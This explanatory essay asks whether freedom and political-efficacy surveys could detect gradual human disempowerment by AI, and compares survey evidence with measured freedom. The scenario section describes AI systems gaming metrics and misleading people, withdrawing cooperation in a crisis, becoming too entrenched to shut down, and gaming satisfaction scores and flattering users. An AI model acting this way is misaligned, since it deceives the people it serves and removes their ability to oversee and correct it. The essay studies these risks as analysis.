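# Can surveys of perceived freedom and control detect a loss of human influence?

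## What do the survey questions ask, and what is human influence?

Surveys of perceived freedom and control ask people how free they are to live as they choose and how much their own actions determine what happens to them. A person's answer to the second question is called their perceived control. In 1952, American researchers asked voters whether people like them had any say in government, and several international surveys now include at least one question about freedom in a person's own life. Economists and psychologists mostly use the answers to explain why some people and some countries are happier than others.

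The growth of artificial intelligence has suggested another use for these surveys, which is to detect gradual disempowerment. This is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems take over people's roles in them. It can happen without a coup or a malfunction, because each handover can look sensible to the people who make it. Asking people how free they feel might not reveal the loss, since some accounts describe people who stay content throughout. Whether the surveys can detect it depends largely on what people are reporting when they answer, and on how that relates to the power they have.

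### Questions about one's own life

The freedom item comes from the Gallup World Poll, which the American polling company Gallup has run since 2005. Interviewers ask people, by telephone or at home, about "your freedom to choose what you do with your life", and people answer that they are either satisfied or dissatisfied with it. Gallup says it typically surveys at least 1,000 people per country, aged 15 and over. It polls some countries twice a year and others only every second year. More than 100,000 people in 140 countries and territories take part each year, according to the World Happiness Report, an annual publication that ranks countries by how people rate their lives.

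For that publication, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) codes each answer as satisfied or dissatisfied and takes the national average. A country's score is therefore the share of its people who are satisfied, and it changes only when people switch from one answer to the other. If someone's freedom shrinks from ample to barely enough and they still answer "satisfied", the score stays the same. Satisfaction also depends on how much freedom people expected, as well as how much they have. Gallup's *People Worldwide More Satisfied With Their Freedom in Life* (2026) describes the item as being about personal, day-to-day freedom, and contrasts it with the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties.

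Helliwell and colleagues use the freedom item as one of six variables, including income and healthy life expectancy, to explain why people in some countries rate their lives higher on a ladder from 0 to 10. They estimate that, other things equal, a country where everybody is satisfied with their freedom would score about 1.5 points higher than a country where nobody is. The gap falls to about 0.7 when they add people's emotions on the previous day to the model, and they infer that much of the link between freedom and life evaluation runs through positive emotion. They chose the six variables for their known links to wellbeing, and using the item to measure power would be a more demanding use than theirs.

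The World Values Survey, an academic project that began in 1981, uses a finer scale. Interviewers first tell respondents that some people feel they have "completely free choice and control over their lives", while others believe that "what they do has no real effect on what happens to them". Respondents then choose a number from 1 ("no choice at all") to 10 ("a great deal of choice") to show how much "freedom of choice and control" they feel they have over the way their lives turn out.

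Those labels mention only choice, although the introduction covers both having choices and having an effect. Respondents who have plenty of choices, none of which changes much, get no guidance on what number to give, and interviewers are instructed to read every question exactly as written, without rephrasing or clarifying it. This is still the question closest to influence, because the introduction at least raises the possibility that a person's actions make no difference.

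The World Values Survey runs every five years, according to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*. The University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page reports that the eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026. In the fifth wave, national teams had to interview at least 1,200 adults in most countries, according to the World Values Survey. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports that the project has surveyed more than 450,000 people in 120 countries in total.

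A newer project, the Global Flourishing Study, surveys the same people every year for five years. Researchers at Baylor and Harvard universities run it with Gallup and the Center for Open Science. Our World in Data's *Self-reported freedom* (2026) reports that it has more than 200,000 participants in over 20 countries, though some drop out after the first year. Participants rate from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree) whether their lives leave them free "to pursue the things that are most important" to them. Because the statement is about pursuing things, a person could strongly agree with it and still have no effect on whether they get them.

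The study's designers tested an earlier version of the statement, "I am free to pursue what is most important", in trial interviews. The *Questionnaire by Dimension and with Explanatory Notes* (2025) reports that people had very different obstacles in mind: family responsibilities, the demands of work and school, money, COVID-19 restrictions, and social restrictions, including those on women. The designers reworded the statement to make it clearer, but the final version still leaves respondents to decide which obstacles to consider, so two people who both answer 8 may be thinking of different ones.

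Psychologists have older questionnaires that measure locus of control, a person's general belief that outcomes follow from their own actions (an internal locus) or from luck, fate and powerful others (an external one). In the best-known questionnaire, which the American psychologist Julian Rotter published in 1966, respondents choose between paired statements. One pair offers "What happens to me is my own doing" and a statement that the speaker sometimes lacks enough control over where their life is going. No single organization runs these questionnaires on a fixed schedule. Psychologists give them to whatever sample a study needs, often a few hundred students or patients. Some national household panels, including Germany's, give a short version to many thousands of adults every few years.

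### Questions about having a say

None of these questions mentions government. Political scientists ask separately about external political efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself. The United Nations defines it by whether people think politicians and institutions will listen to ordinary citizens' opinions and act on them, and uses it as an official measure of progress towards its development goals.

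The classic statement is "People like me don't have any say about what the government does." The American National Election Studies, an academic survey of US voters that usually samples between one thousand and a few thousand people, has regularly asked respondents whether they agree with it since 1952. Respondents could answer "agree" or "disagree", and since 1988 they could also answer "neither", according to the blog post *I don't make the rules, part 2* (2021). The General Social Survey, another long-running American survey, offers five answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

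The negative wording confuses people, because someone who feels powerless has to agree with the statement. Trial interviews for the Global Flourishing Study revealed this confusion, and the *Questionnaire by Dimension and with Explanatory Notes* gives the reworded statement as "People like me have a say about what the government does", with the answers agree, disagree and unsure. The European Social Survey, which runs every two years, avoids the problem by asking a direct question. Since 2016 its interviewers have asked how much the country's political system "allows people like you to have a say in what the government does", with five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". They then ask a similar question about having "an influence on politics". According to the United Nations, the European Social Survey covered 29 European countries in 2018, and the World Values Survey tried the first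 of the two questions in 15 countries at about the same time.

The European survey usefully asks about both having a say and having influence, which are different things. For example, people at a public meeting have a say but no influence if the council listens to them and then does what it had already decided to do.

### Human influence

Human influence is the degree to which outcomes would have been different if people had wanted or chosen differently. The definition is counterfactual, so applying it to an outcome means asking whether that outcome would have changed if the people concerned had wanted something else and the rest of the world had stayed the same.

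People can get what they want without passing this test. A farmer who hopes for rain and gets it has not influenced the weather. The same can happen in politics. Suppose two towns each build a bypass to the north, where most of their residents wanted it. In the first town, the council polled the residents and would have built to the south if they had preferred that. In the second, ministry engineers chose the northern route from traffic data, and nobody read the residents' letters. Residents of both towns may be equally pleased with their bypass, but only those in the first town influenced where it went.

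The result of the test also depends on whose wishes vary. In the two towns, a single resident who changed her mind would have moved neither road, while all the residents together would have moved one of them. Someone can therefore have almost no influence alone but belong to a public that has a great deal, and a question about "my life" may miss that entirely. The definition refers to a degree of influence because influence is seldom all or nothing. Residents might be able to shift a route by half a mile but not stop the road.

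The definition depends on a distinction between effective power and control, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, lectures published in 1985. Both are ways of judging how free a person is. Effective power is the person's ability to get the results they would choose, whoever carries the choice out. Control means that the person does the choosing.

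A person can have effective power or control without the other. When a patient is unconscious after an accident and the surgeon can use either of two treatments, a friend who knows the patient's convictions might name the one she would want. The friend would have named the other if her convictions had been different, so the patient has effective power over her treatment but no control over it. Conversely, a shopper who picks carefully among ten brands of soap, all filled from the same vat, fully controls the choice but has no power over what she washes with.

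Sen argued that people in a complex society cannot control everything in their own lives, and that how others use the control they have still affects people's freedom. He therefore did not regard effective power without control as a poor substitute. Most of us do not inspect our own drinking water, and we would be less free in any sense we care about if we had to. Effective power counts as influence under the counterfactual definition, because outcomes that follow people's wishes would have been different if the wishes had been different.

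### Four things that are easily confused

A person can feel in charge or really be in charge, either of their own life or of a decision they share with others. The table combines these two distinctions and places each question by what its answers record.

| | What it is | Questions that record it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control of one's own life | A belief that one is free to choose, or that one's actions decide how life goes | Gallup freedom item; World Values Survey choice and control (1–10); Global Flourishing Study freedom statement (0–10); Rotter's paired statements |
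| Feeling that one has a say in collective decisions | A belief that government responds to people like oneself | "People like me" statements in the American surveys and the Global Flourishing Study; "have a say" question in the European Social Survey and World Values Survey |
| Having real personal options | What a person could do, get or refuse if they tried | None |
| Having real collective influence | How far laws, budgets or wages would have differed had people wanted otherwise | None |

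Although two rows of the table are empty, the answers are still some evidence about real options and real influence. People know a good deal about their own options. A tenant who says she could not afford to move has probably looked at the rents. Collective influence is much harder for any one person to judge, because it depends on what a government or a market would have done if millions of people had wanted something else, and hardly anyone gets to observe that. So a report of personal freedom is a more trustworthy guide to personal options than a report of having a say is to collective influence. Using the freedom item as a guide to collective influence requires two inferences, one from perception to reality and one from the personal to the collective.

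Suppose a woman leaves her savings, her job applications and her choice of flat to an AI system. For three years it has picked exactly what she would have picked. She could not stop it if it did otherwise, because her bank and her landlord now deal only with the system and ignore her instructions. Does she have influence over her own life?

She lacks control in Sen's sense, since she does none of the choosing. Whether she has effective power depends on why the system's picks match her wishes. If the system works out what she wants and acts on it, she would have got a different flat if she had wanted one, so she has influence by the counterfactual test. If it follows a fixed plan that happens to suit her, a different wish would have changed nothing, and she is like the farmer with the rain. Her three years of good results cannot show which is true, because in that time she never wanted anything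 the system did not choose.

Even on the better reading, her influence lasts only as long as the system keeps following her wishes. Some philosophers would say that this is too little. Philip Pettit, who defends a view of freedom as the absence of domination, holds that a person who lives at a master's mercy is unfree however well the master behaves. Someone closer to Sen could reply that her influence is still worth having, though she has no means of keeping it.

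If she took the surveys, she would say she is satisfied with her freedom to choose what she does with her life, or at least has no complaint. She can pursue what matters to her, so she would give the Global Flourishing Study question a 9. The World Values Survey question mentions people whose actions have no real effect, which might make her hesitate, but her life has turned out as she would have wished, so 8 seems an honest answer. She would give the same answers if the system were following a fixed plan. She would answer differently only if she knew how the system chooses, or had at least once wanted something it would not give her.

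## Do accounts of gradual loss of control predict that people will feel satisfied?

The woman who let an AI system handle her savings, job applications and flat stayed content throughout. In the best-known accounts of gradual disempowerment, most people are in a similar position for at least a while. The accounts differ on how long this lasts and what ends it. They do not discuss survey questions, so any forecast of how people would answer is an inference from the lives they describe.

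### What people feel in each account

In the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019), the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that trial and error works well for goals that someone can score quickly. He distinguishes some of these goals from the things people care about. Reported life satisfaction differs from a good life, reported crimes from actual crime, and wealth on paper from effective control over resources. He expects machine learning to make institutions extremely good at improving the measures. In his account, companies will profit by manipulating their customers, police forces will make people feel safe by hiding their own failures, and advisers will persuade investors who try to change the world with their wealth that they have succeeded when they have not.

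Those investors would sincerely choose a high number on the World Values Survey question about choice and control, so their answers would overstate how much they have.

The public in this essay is not especially content, though. Christiano writes that many people already have "a vague sense that something has gone wrong", and he expects populist pushes for reform, most of them badly aimed. People get richer for a while, and intellectuals disagree about whether things are going well. In the second half of the essay, AI systems that gained influence by being useful stop cooperating during a crisis, such as a war or serious cyberattack, when people can no longer recover from the failure. Generals might give an order and find that nothing happens, and by then the public's mood would be obvious without a survey.

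People are happier in a story that Christiano wrote in 2021. AI systems run factories, investment and defence in ways that no human understands, so people judge the systems by results: whether their savings grow, and whether their cities survive in war games. When a system cheats, engineers add more sensors and audits. Many people find all this frightening, and Christiano compares them to passengers on a train going too fast to jump off. But they have beautiful new homes, they are healthier and better educated, and most of them are happy. This is partly because they choose their course using forecasts, and would have chosen a different one if the forecasts had shown them becoming unhappy. Eventually the machinery for detecting problems fails completely, and no report shows it.

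In Christiano's 2021 story, which he did not offer as his best guess, aligning AI is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes an economy that no longer needs people in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Management software becomes good enough to run companies, and companies that use it sparingly fall behind. The automated companies start to trade mostly with one another, in what Critch calls a production web. They replace nearly all their workers, who receive "very generous retirement packages", and sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Nobody can make a legal case against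 the companies, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers and the consumers are doing well. A satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem for the same reason.

In Critch's story, people do become certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then the companies are too well defended, and too essential to meeting basic needs, to stop. In one version, some people had already asked their governments to shut down the production web, and the governments found that they would have to fight a civil war to do it. People are alarmed about who is in charge while goods are still cheap, before farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen run short and nobody survives.

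The most detailed account is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depended on them, for example as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill those roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, and so do deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how individuals use AI, describes the result as a narrower range of actions through which people can influence such systems.

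Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people lose influence and can no longer secure basic needs. The absolute kind might happen because machines can make more profitable use of the same land and energy. Under relative disempowerment, apparent prosperity may mask the loss, so satisfaction could hold up for years and then fall. It might fall less than expected, because Kulveit and colleagues think entertainment and pleasant states of mind could stay cheap even when necessities do not. They also warn that people may never recognise the harm.

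A person could feel in control of their life while humanity loses control of its future, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) helps explain how. It defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. One group can also be in control of a situation in which another group is not. A retired manager in Critch's story can choose where to live, whom to see and what to cook, and can act on those choices, but she and her neighbours together cannot decide how much farmland the companies take. If Gallup asks about her freedom to choose what she does with her life, she will reasonably think about her personal choices.

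The table gives the most likely answers to three types of survey question under each account.

| Account | Freedom to choose in one's own life | Whether one's actions have an effect | Having a say in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, before the breakdown | High or rising while people get richer | High, and mistaken for people whose advisers mislead them | Unclear, because politicians work at seeming responsive while public unease grows |
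| Christiano's 2021 story | High until the final failure | Probably falling as people resign themselves | Probably falling early |
| Critch's production web | High while goods are cheap, then falling with shortages | High in private life until the shortages | Falling once people see that governments cannot stop the companies |
| Kulveit and colleagues, relative disempowerment | High or rising | High, or slipping as jobs disappear | High if people still vote and do not notice that it matters less |
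| Kulveit and colleagues, absolute disempowerment | Falling, though cheap entertainment may soften the fall | Falling | Falling |

Questions about personal freedom, such as the Gallup freedom item, are the least useful as a warning, because in every account the answers stay high until well after people have lost influence. Answers to questions about having a say might drop sooner in Critch's story and in Christiano's from 2021, since people in both can see that events are beyond their control while their own lives are still comfortable. The World Values Survey question falls between the two, since its introduction might prompt some respondents to think about the wider world.

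### Satisfaction as a target

These forecasts assume that people will keep answering the questions much as they do now. But Christiano lists reported life satisfaction among measurable goals, which suggests that their answers might change. An AI system could be given the job of raising satisfaction scores, or could learn that it earns more approval when they rise.

A city might let an AI system spend part of its budget and score the system on how many residents say they are satisfied with their freedom. The system could extend the bus routes, so that people without cars can take jobs further away. It could also send residents a cheerful message on the morning of the interview, or show them fewer stories about cities with better buses. Any of these might raise the score, but messages cost much less than extending bus routes. A system that learns by trial and error will shift towards the messages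 unless someone stops it, so after a few years the score could reach a record high with no change in the bus service. This could happen even if the system doesn't understand what freedom is or intend to deceive anybody.

The freedom item is particularly likely to miss a loss of influence because it asks about satisfaction, which a system can raise by lowering people's expectations. Questions about having a say could miss it too. Christiano expects that legislation may be optimised to look as if it helps constituents, which would persuade some of them that the government is listening.

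In Christiano's 2021 story, satisfaction stops being a sign of influence, even though people are as happy as they say they are. They used forecasts of unhappiness to rule out the courses of action that would have caused it, so they would be happy on any course that remained. The forecasts did not show whether they would also keep any influence. A survey would therefore have given no warning, even if everyone had answered it accurately.

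Gallup polls each country too rarely to give a system that learns by trial and error much feedback. Ratings inside an app arrive all day, so AI companies are more likely to optimise those. Sycophantic chatbots are already a mild example. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes how optimising chatbots for engagement or users' preferences can make them agree with people and validate even harmful beliefs. A few hundred million flattered users could slightly raise a national survey's scores without anyone intending it. The size of that effect is a guess, though, and a person can enjoy a flattering chatbot and still tell Gallup that she feels trapped.

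### The charge that the theory cannot be tested

The table suggests that no survey result could count against the theory of gradual disempowerment. Satisfaction would fit relative disempowerment, misery would fit absolute disempowerment, and a vague unease would fit what Christiano described in 2019.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI, makes a broader version of this complaint. It demands that a theory make testable predictions about earlier systems, and calls a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". It does not demand evidence of a hostile superintelligence that already exists, which would be unreasonable. The book is about a sudden catastrophe, but it is fair to demand testable predictions from gradual accounts as well. The demand may be easier for them to meet, since a slow process should leave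 traces along the way.

The best reply is that these accounts should be tested on something other than satisfaction. People with high blood pressure may feel well or ill, but doctors can still test for it with a cuff. Kulveit and colleagues say little that is definite about how people will feel. But if they are right, human influence should shrink as institutions stop depending on people, and they propose ways to measure this in the economy, culture and politics. Suppose that AI systems did most of the work in some country, and that for decades its voters could still throw out a government, reverse its policies and shut down systems they disliked. That would be strong evidence against the theory, however people in the country felt.

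Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar case about permanent disempowerment, which they think could happen while people remain "numerous and materially prosperous". Nobody can run an experiment on permanent outcomes, so they suggest estimating the probabilities of steps along the way, such as how often people detect dangerous behaviour by an AI system in time to respond, and how often their intervention then works. They also advise against combining these measures into a single score, because economic benefit, oversight and the ability to contest decisions can move in different directions. A satisfaction score has this problem, since economic benefit could raise it while people were losing the ability to contest decisions.

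It also helps to treat the accounts as separate theories, because much of their apparent ability to fit any evidence comes from pooling forecasts that contradict each other. In Christiano's 2021 story, people are happy almost to the end, so a long decline in happiness while AI took over the economy would count against it. The same decline would be unsurprising on Kulveit and colleagues' account if people were running short of necessities, but harder to explain if they were prosperous and still firmly in charge.

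The reply is still incomplete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is sympathetic to the idea of gradual disempowerment, but asks for a formal framework that defines it, even within the narrow field of military AI. It also warns that control will decrease subtly and that people might not detect this before human authority has gone. Without an agreed definition, a believer can wait for the data and then decide which records mattered. Predictions about "other records" only answer the sceptic if someone specifies beforehand which records those are and what result would count against the theory.

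### Would people really stay quiet?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, has a different objection, which is that gradual accounts are wrong about how people behave. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both accounts allow for feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, and the public in both mostly looks on.

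People interpret what is happening to them and organise in response. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and a few activists have gone on hunger strike against the development of more advanced systems. Jedlička adds a psychological mechanism called reactance, in which people who see a freedom they value under threat become motivated to win it back. He expects some people to grow attached to AI systems and dependent on the industry for their income, and others to turn against both, until the two camps come into political conflict. He calls such a break a social singularity, and it could happen well before AI reaches any technical threshold because people act on what they think is coming.

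If that is right, surveys look more useful, because people who resent losing a freedom are unlikely to tell an interviewer that they are satisfied with it. Scores on the freedom item should then fall while there is still time to act. They might fall only in some groups, however, and rising satisfaction in others could cancel that out in Gallup's national score. A worldwide average could also hide differences between countries, which Jedlička expects because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and the Chinese government has more control over what people hear about AI.

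His historical examples fit some stages of disempowerment better than others. The machine breakers were losing their livelihoods, whereas Critch's workers leave with generous pensions, and few people in that position are known to have rioted. Reactance also depends on noticing a threat, and people may not notice relative disempowerment. So the critique is more persuasive about job losses and open restrictions than about a slow loss of collective influence among people whose own lives are improving. It also applies to some accounts more than others. Christiano's 2019 essay includes populist revolts, but he doubts that they will be well directed and expects that countries that really slow down will fall behind their rivals.

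Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest breaks out, seemingly from nowhere, and notes that revolutions have often surprised even their participants. In that case, survey scores would stay high for years and then fall sharply within months.

### How much should a survey result change anyone's mind?

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if a theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. A ratio of 1 means the result should not change anyone's confidence in the theory, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the result should matter. This ratio is more informative than a statement that the result is "compatible" with the theory, because nearly any result is compatible with nearly any theory to some degree.

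The figures that follow are invented to show how the reasoning works. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that people in her country are losing influence to AI systems. She thinks there is a 70% chance that satisfaction would hold steady or rise if they are losing influence, and an 80% chance if they are not. The 70% figure is a little lower because hardship or unrest might already have begun.

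Among 1,000 countries like hers, people would be losing influence in 200, and satisfaction would be stable or rising in 140 of those (200 × 0.7). People would be keeping their influence in the other 800, and satisfaction would be stable or rising in 640 of those (800 × 0.8). If her country's survey shows stable or rising satisfaction, her country is one of these 780, and people are losing influence in 140 of them, or about 18%. The result barely changes her estimate, which was 20% before the survey.

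She would learn somewhat more from a fall in satisfaction. Satisfaction would fall in 60 of the 200 countries where people were losing influence and in 160 of the 800 where they were keeping it, so people would be losing influence in about 27% of the countries with a fall (60 of 220). She would be more worried than before, but would still think it more likely than not that people were keeping their influence. Satisfaction falls for many reasons, and recessions are much more common than disempowerment.

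Suppose she has a better indicator, perhaps a record of whether officials still change automated decisions when the public objects. The probability of a reassuring result is 0.1 if people are losing influence and 0.7 if they are not.

| Result (all figures invented) | Probability if influence is being lost | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
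| Satisfaction is stable or rises | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.875 | about 18% |
| Satisfaction falls | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | about 27% |
| Better indicator is reassuring | 0.1 | 0.7 | about 0.14 | about 3% |
| Better indicator is alarming | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | about 43% |

A reassuring result from the better indicator would lower her estimate from 20% to about 3%, because only 20 of the 200 countries would produce it, compared with 560 of the 800. She could reasonably stop worrying for a while. An alarming result would raise her estimate from 20% to about 43%. The better indicator gives a false alarm in three out of ten countries where nothing is wrong, but it is still useful because its results there differ a lot from its results in countries where something is wrong.

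Interviewing more people would not fix the satisfaction survey. With a million respondents, she would know almost exactly what percentage of the country was satisfied, but the probabilities would still be 0.7 and 0.8. Repeating the survey every year would help less than it seems to, because the results would not be independent. Whatever keeps people content this year, whether real freedom or cheap goods, will probably keep them content next year too. If the results were independent, ten reassuring ones in a row would lower her estimate to about 6%.

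A different view of how people react would change the calculation. Someone persuaded by Jedlička might think that people who were losing influence would usually notice and object, and so put the probability of satisfaction staying stable in that case at only 0.3. Stable satisfaction would then lower her probability that people are losing influence from 20% to about 9%, and a fall in satisfaction would raise it to about 47%. Someone who thinks that AI systems will end up optimising satisfaction might put the probability of stable satisfaction at 0.95 whether or not people are losing influence. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and she should ignore the survey.

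The disagreement between Jedlička and the writers he criticises is therefore also about whether these surveys are worth consulting. Neither side has survey evidence about populations that lost influence to AI, but there is evidence about what people told interviewers when they lost freedom or power in other ways.

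## Have the answers followed actual freedom across countries and over time?

For two decades, Gallup has asked people whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. That is long enough for people in some countries to gain freedom and people in others to lose it. In 2006, 71% of adults in the median country were satisfied, according to a 2026 review by Gallup. The figure fell to 65% in 2008, during the global financial crisis, and then climbed. It has stayed close to 80% since 2017 and reached its highest level, 82% across 138 countries, in 2025.

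Freedom House recorded the opposite trend, a steady worldwide decline in political rights and civil liberties. Its analysts give each country up to 40 points for political rights, such as choosing the government in fair elections, and up to 60 for civil liberties, such as freedom of expression. If both records are right, people grew more satisfied with their freedom while many were losing some of it.

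The two measures also differ on which countries are free. Both are high in the Nordic countries, where people are satisfied and have strong legal rights. But more than 90% of people are satisfied in Cambodia, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which score very low on outside measures of freedom, and only 48% are satisfied in Greece, which scores high. Sampling error on 1,000 respondents is only about 3 points either way, which is too small to explain these mismatches.

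Gallup surveyed 108 countries in both 2006 and 2025. Satisfaction rose by at least 10 points in 54 of them and fell by that much in only eight.

| Largest rises | Points | Large falls | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | +54 | Greece | −22 |
| Albania | +42 | Lebanon | −18 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | +39 | United States | −16 |
| Serbia | +38 | France | −15 |
| Montenegro | +37 | United Kingdom | −13 |
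| Georgia | +34 | Canada | −10 |
| Moldova | +34 | | |

The seven largest rises were all in the Balkans, the Caucasus or Eastern Europe. Some probably reflect real gains. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the Cato Institute's *Human Freedom Index 2025 Country Profiles* (2025) ranks Albania 39th of 165 countries and territories for overall freedom. But communist rule had ended in most of the region about fifteen years before Gallup's first survey, so its end can't easily explain a rise that started around 2009. The median across 29 countries in the region rose from 49% that year to 82% in 2025. These countries include Russia and Kyrgyzstan as well as Estonia and Poland, and at least half of adults in each of the 29 have been satisfied since 2017.

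Money explains more of the variation in answers. Gallup found a strong link between satisfaction with freedom and how people feel about their household finances. In countries where satisfaction is high, few adults usually say they find it difficult to get by on their present income. This would help explain the low point in 2008 and the falls in Greece and Lebanon, which both went through severe economic crises. These answers are partly reasonable, because savings give people real options, such as leaving a bad job or moving to another city. But a country can become richer and less democratic at the same time, and its score on the freedom item may then rise.

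Freedom House's scores don't measure human influence either, as Greece shows. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the terms of an international bailout, and about a week later their government accepted terms at least as harsh. Greeks still had free elections and a free press, but their votes had changed very little on the most important question facing the country. Some of the Greeks who told Gallup they were dissatisfied may have been reporting a real loss of collective influence that a rating of rights would miss. More of them were probably thinking about wages and unemployment, but we can't tell the two groups apart from their answers.

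### Comparing felt freedom with measured freedom

Among wealthy nations, the answers have followed actual freedom only weakly. In a comparison of 49 of these nations, average answers to the World Values Survey question about choice and control had a correlation of 0.32 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with an index of economic, political and private freedom. They had nearly the same correlation (0.29) with access to newspapers and the internet, a proxy for people's awareness of their options.

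A correlation of 0.32 means that differences in measured freedom account for about a tenth of the variation in felt freedom. Felt freedom was much more strongly correlated with average happiness, at 0.64, which accounts for about two fifths of the variation. So the amount of choice and control that people in a wealthy country report is a better guide to how happy they are than to how free they are. The comparison may understate the link with freedom, because most wealthy countries are fairly free and so differ less in measured freedom. Only about thirty of the countries had complete data.

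*Free to Choose?* (Pitlik and Rode, 2014) got a clearer result from the same question, using individual answers from 262,362 people in 76 countries. It measured economic freedom with an index from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, which scores countries from 0 to 10. A country scores well if it has secure property rights, stable money, open trade, light regulation and a small government. The analysis included a separate term for each country, so that lasting national differences in how people answer would not distort the results, and controlled for people's health, jobs and relative income.

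One extra point of economic freedom went with a rise of about 0.19 points in felt control on the ten-point scale, about the same as moving up two tenths of the income distribution and less than half the effect of being in good health. The poorest tenth of people gained most, almost 0.3 points, while the effect on the richest was too small to distinguish from zero. This makes sense if respondents are thinking about their own options, since a rule that makes it hard to open a market stall matters most to people who might want to open one.

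Democracy had no significant effect in the same analysis. Pitlik and Rode tried several other democracy indices, and none had a significant effect once they accounted for economic freedom. In an alternative statistical model, democracy did have a significant effect, but each point on a ten-point democracy scale added only 0.02 points of felt control. At that rate, going from complete dictatorship to full democracy would add 0.2 points.

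This weakens the case for using the question to detect a loss of collective influence, because democracy is the closest measure of collective influence in the data. But the analysis had little chance of finding an effect, because it drew on only 178 national surveys, fewer than three per country on average, and in many countries the political system barely changed between surveys. Other researchers have attributed the long rise in felt control partly to democratisation.

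Pitlik, Redín and Rode (2015), in *Economic Freedom, Individual Perceptions of Life Control, and Life Satisfaction*, found a simple average answer of 7.0 in democracies and 6.5 in autocracies, but individual countries often break the pattern. Kuwait and Qatar, where ruling families hold most of the power, averaged 8.0 and 7.9, among the ten highest. India and Ghana averaged 5.5 and 5.2, among the ten lowest, although voters in both have repeatedly removed governments from office.

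These studies all used the World Values Survey, which asks people how much choice and control they have. Gallup asks whether they are satisfied with the amount they have. In *Freedom and Happiness in Nations*, Abdur Rahman and Veenhoven (2018) treat these as separate attitudes, and point out that a person can be unfree and content with that, or fairly free and want more freedom.

Satisfaction follows legal freedom no better. *Does Legal Freedom Satisfy?* (Berggren and Bjørnskov, 2022) compared answers to the Gallup item with seven kinds of legal freedom, including the rule of law and freedom of movement, expression and assembly, in 133 countries from 2008 to 2018. It found no robust overall relationship. Freedom of assembly came closest to having one, but a five-point gain on its ten-point scale was associated with a rise of only about 4 percentage points in the share of people satisfied.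 That link was roughly three times as strong in democracies as in autocracies.

Confidence in the national government was a much better predictor. When confidence was 10 points higher, satisfaction with freedom was nearly 3 points higher, other things equal. Satisfaction might therefore rise under a popular leader who weakens the courts, at least while the leader stays popular.

Answers also tend to move with people's general satisfaction over time. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* includes an analysis of 41 nations that took part in the World Values Survey at least twice, ten or more years apart. Where people came to feel they had more free choice, they usually became more satisfied with their lives. The coefficient was 0.48, and it was still 0.33 after the researchers controlled for changes in democracy, income, religiosity, national pride and tolerance. This may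 be because greater freedom made people happier or because happier people felt freer. In the second case, anything that made people happier would raise the freedom score.

### Sudden losses

Averages across dozens of countries can hide a strong response in the few places where people lost a great deal of freedom. Afghanistan after the Taliban returned to power in August 2021 is an especially clear case. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2023* (2023) gives the country 0 out of 4 for equal political rights and electoral opportunities, because no group there has these rights or opportunities.

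Afghans' satisfaction with their freedom fell after the Taliban takeover, but slowly. A year later, 36% were satisfied, which only matched the previous low, according to Gallup's *Afghans See Women Treated Worse After a Year Under Taliban* (Nusratty and Ray, 2022). Among women the figure was 29%, a new low, which implies roughly 43% for men. In July 2023, women's satisfaction dropped to 11%, the lowest Gallup had ever recorded for any population, according to *Freedom Fades, Suffering Remains for Women in Afghanistan* (Nusratty and Ray, 2023). Men's satisfaction was also at its lowest by then, though still higher than women's.

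Afghan men and women lost their say in government on the same day. Women also lost secondary schooling, most jobs and the right to visit parks, and they were much less satisfied than men. This gap suggests that people answer the item mainly by thinking about restrictions on their own lives.

General misery can't explain why Afghan women's satisfaction with their freedom fell by 18 points in 2023. Gallup classes people as suffering if they rate both their present life and their expected life in five years at 4 or below on a ladder from 0 to 10. By that measure, 98% of Afghan women were suffering in 2022 and 96% in 2023, so their overall view of life hardly changed. The freedom question can evidently detect something that these life ratings don't. Nusratty and Ray think the drop was delayed because women only gradually realised that the restrictions would last.

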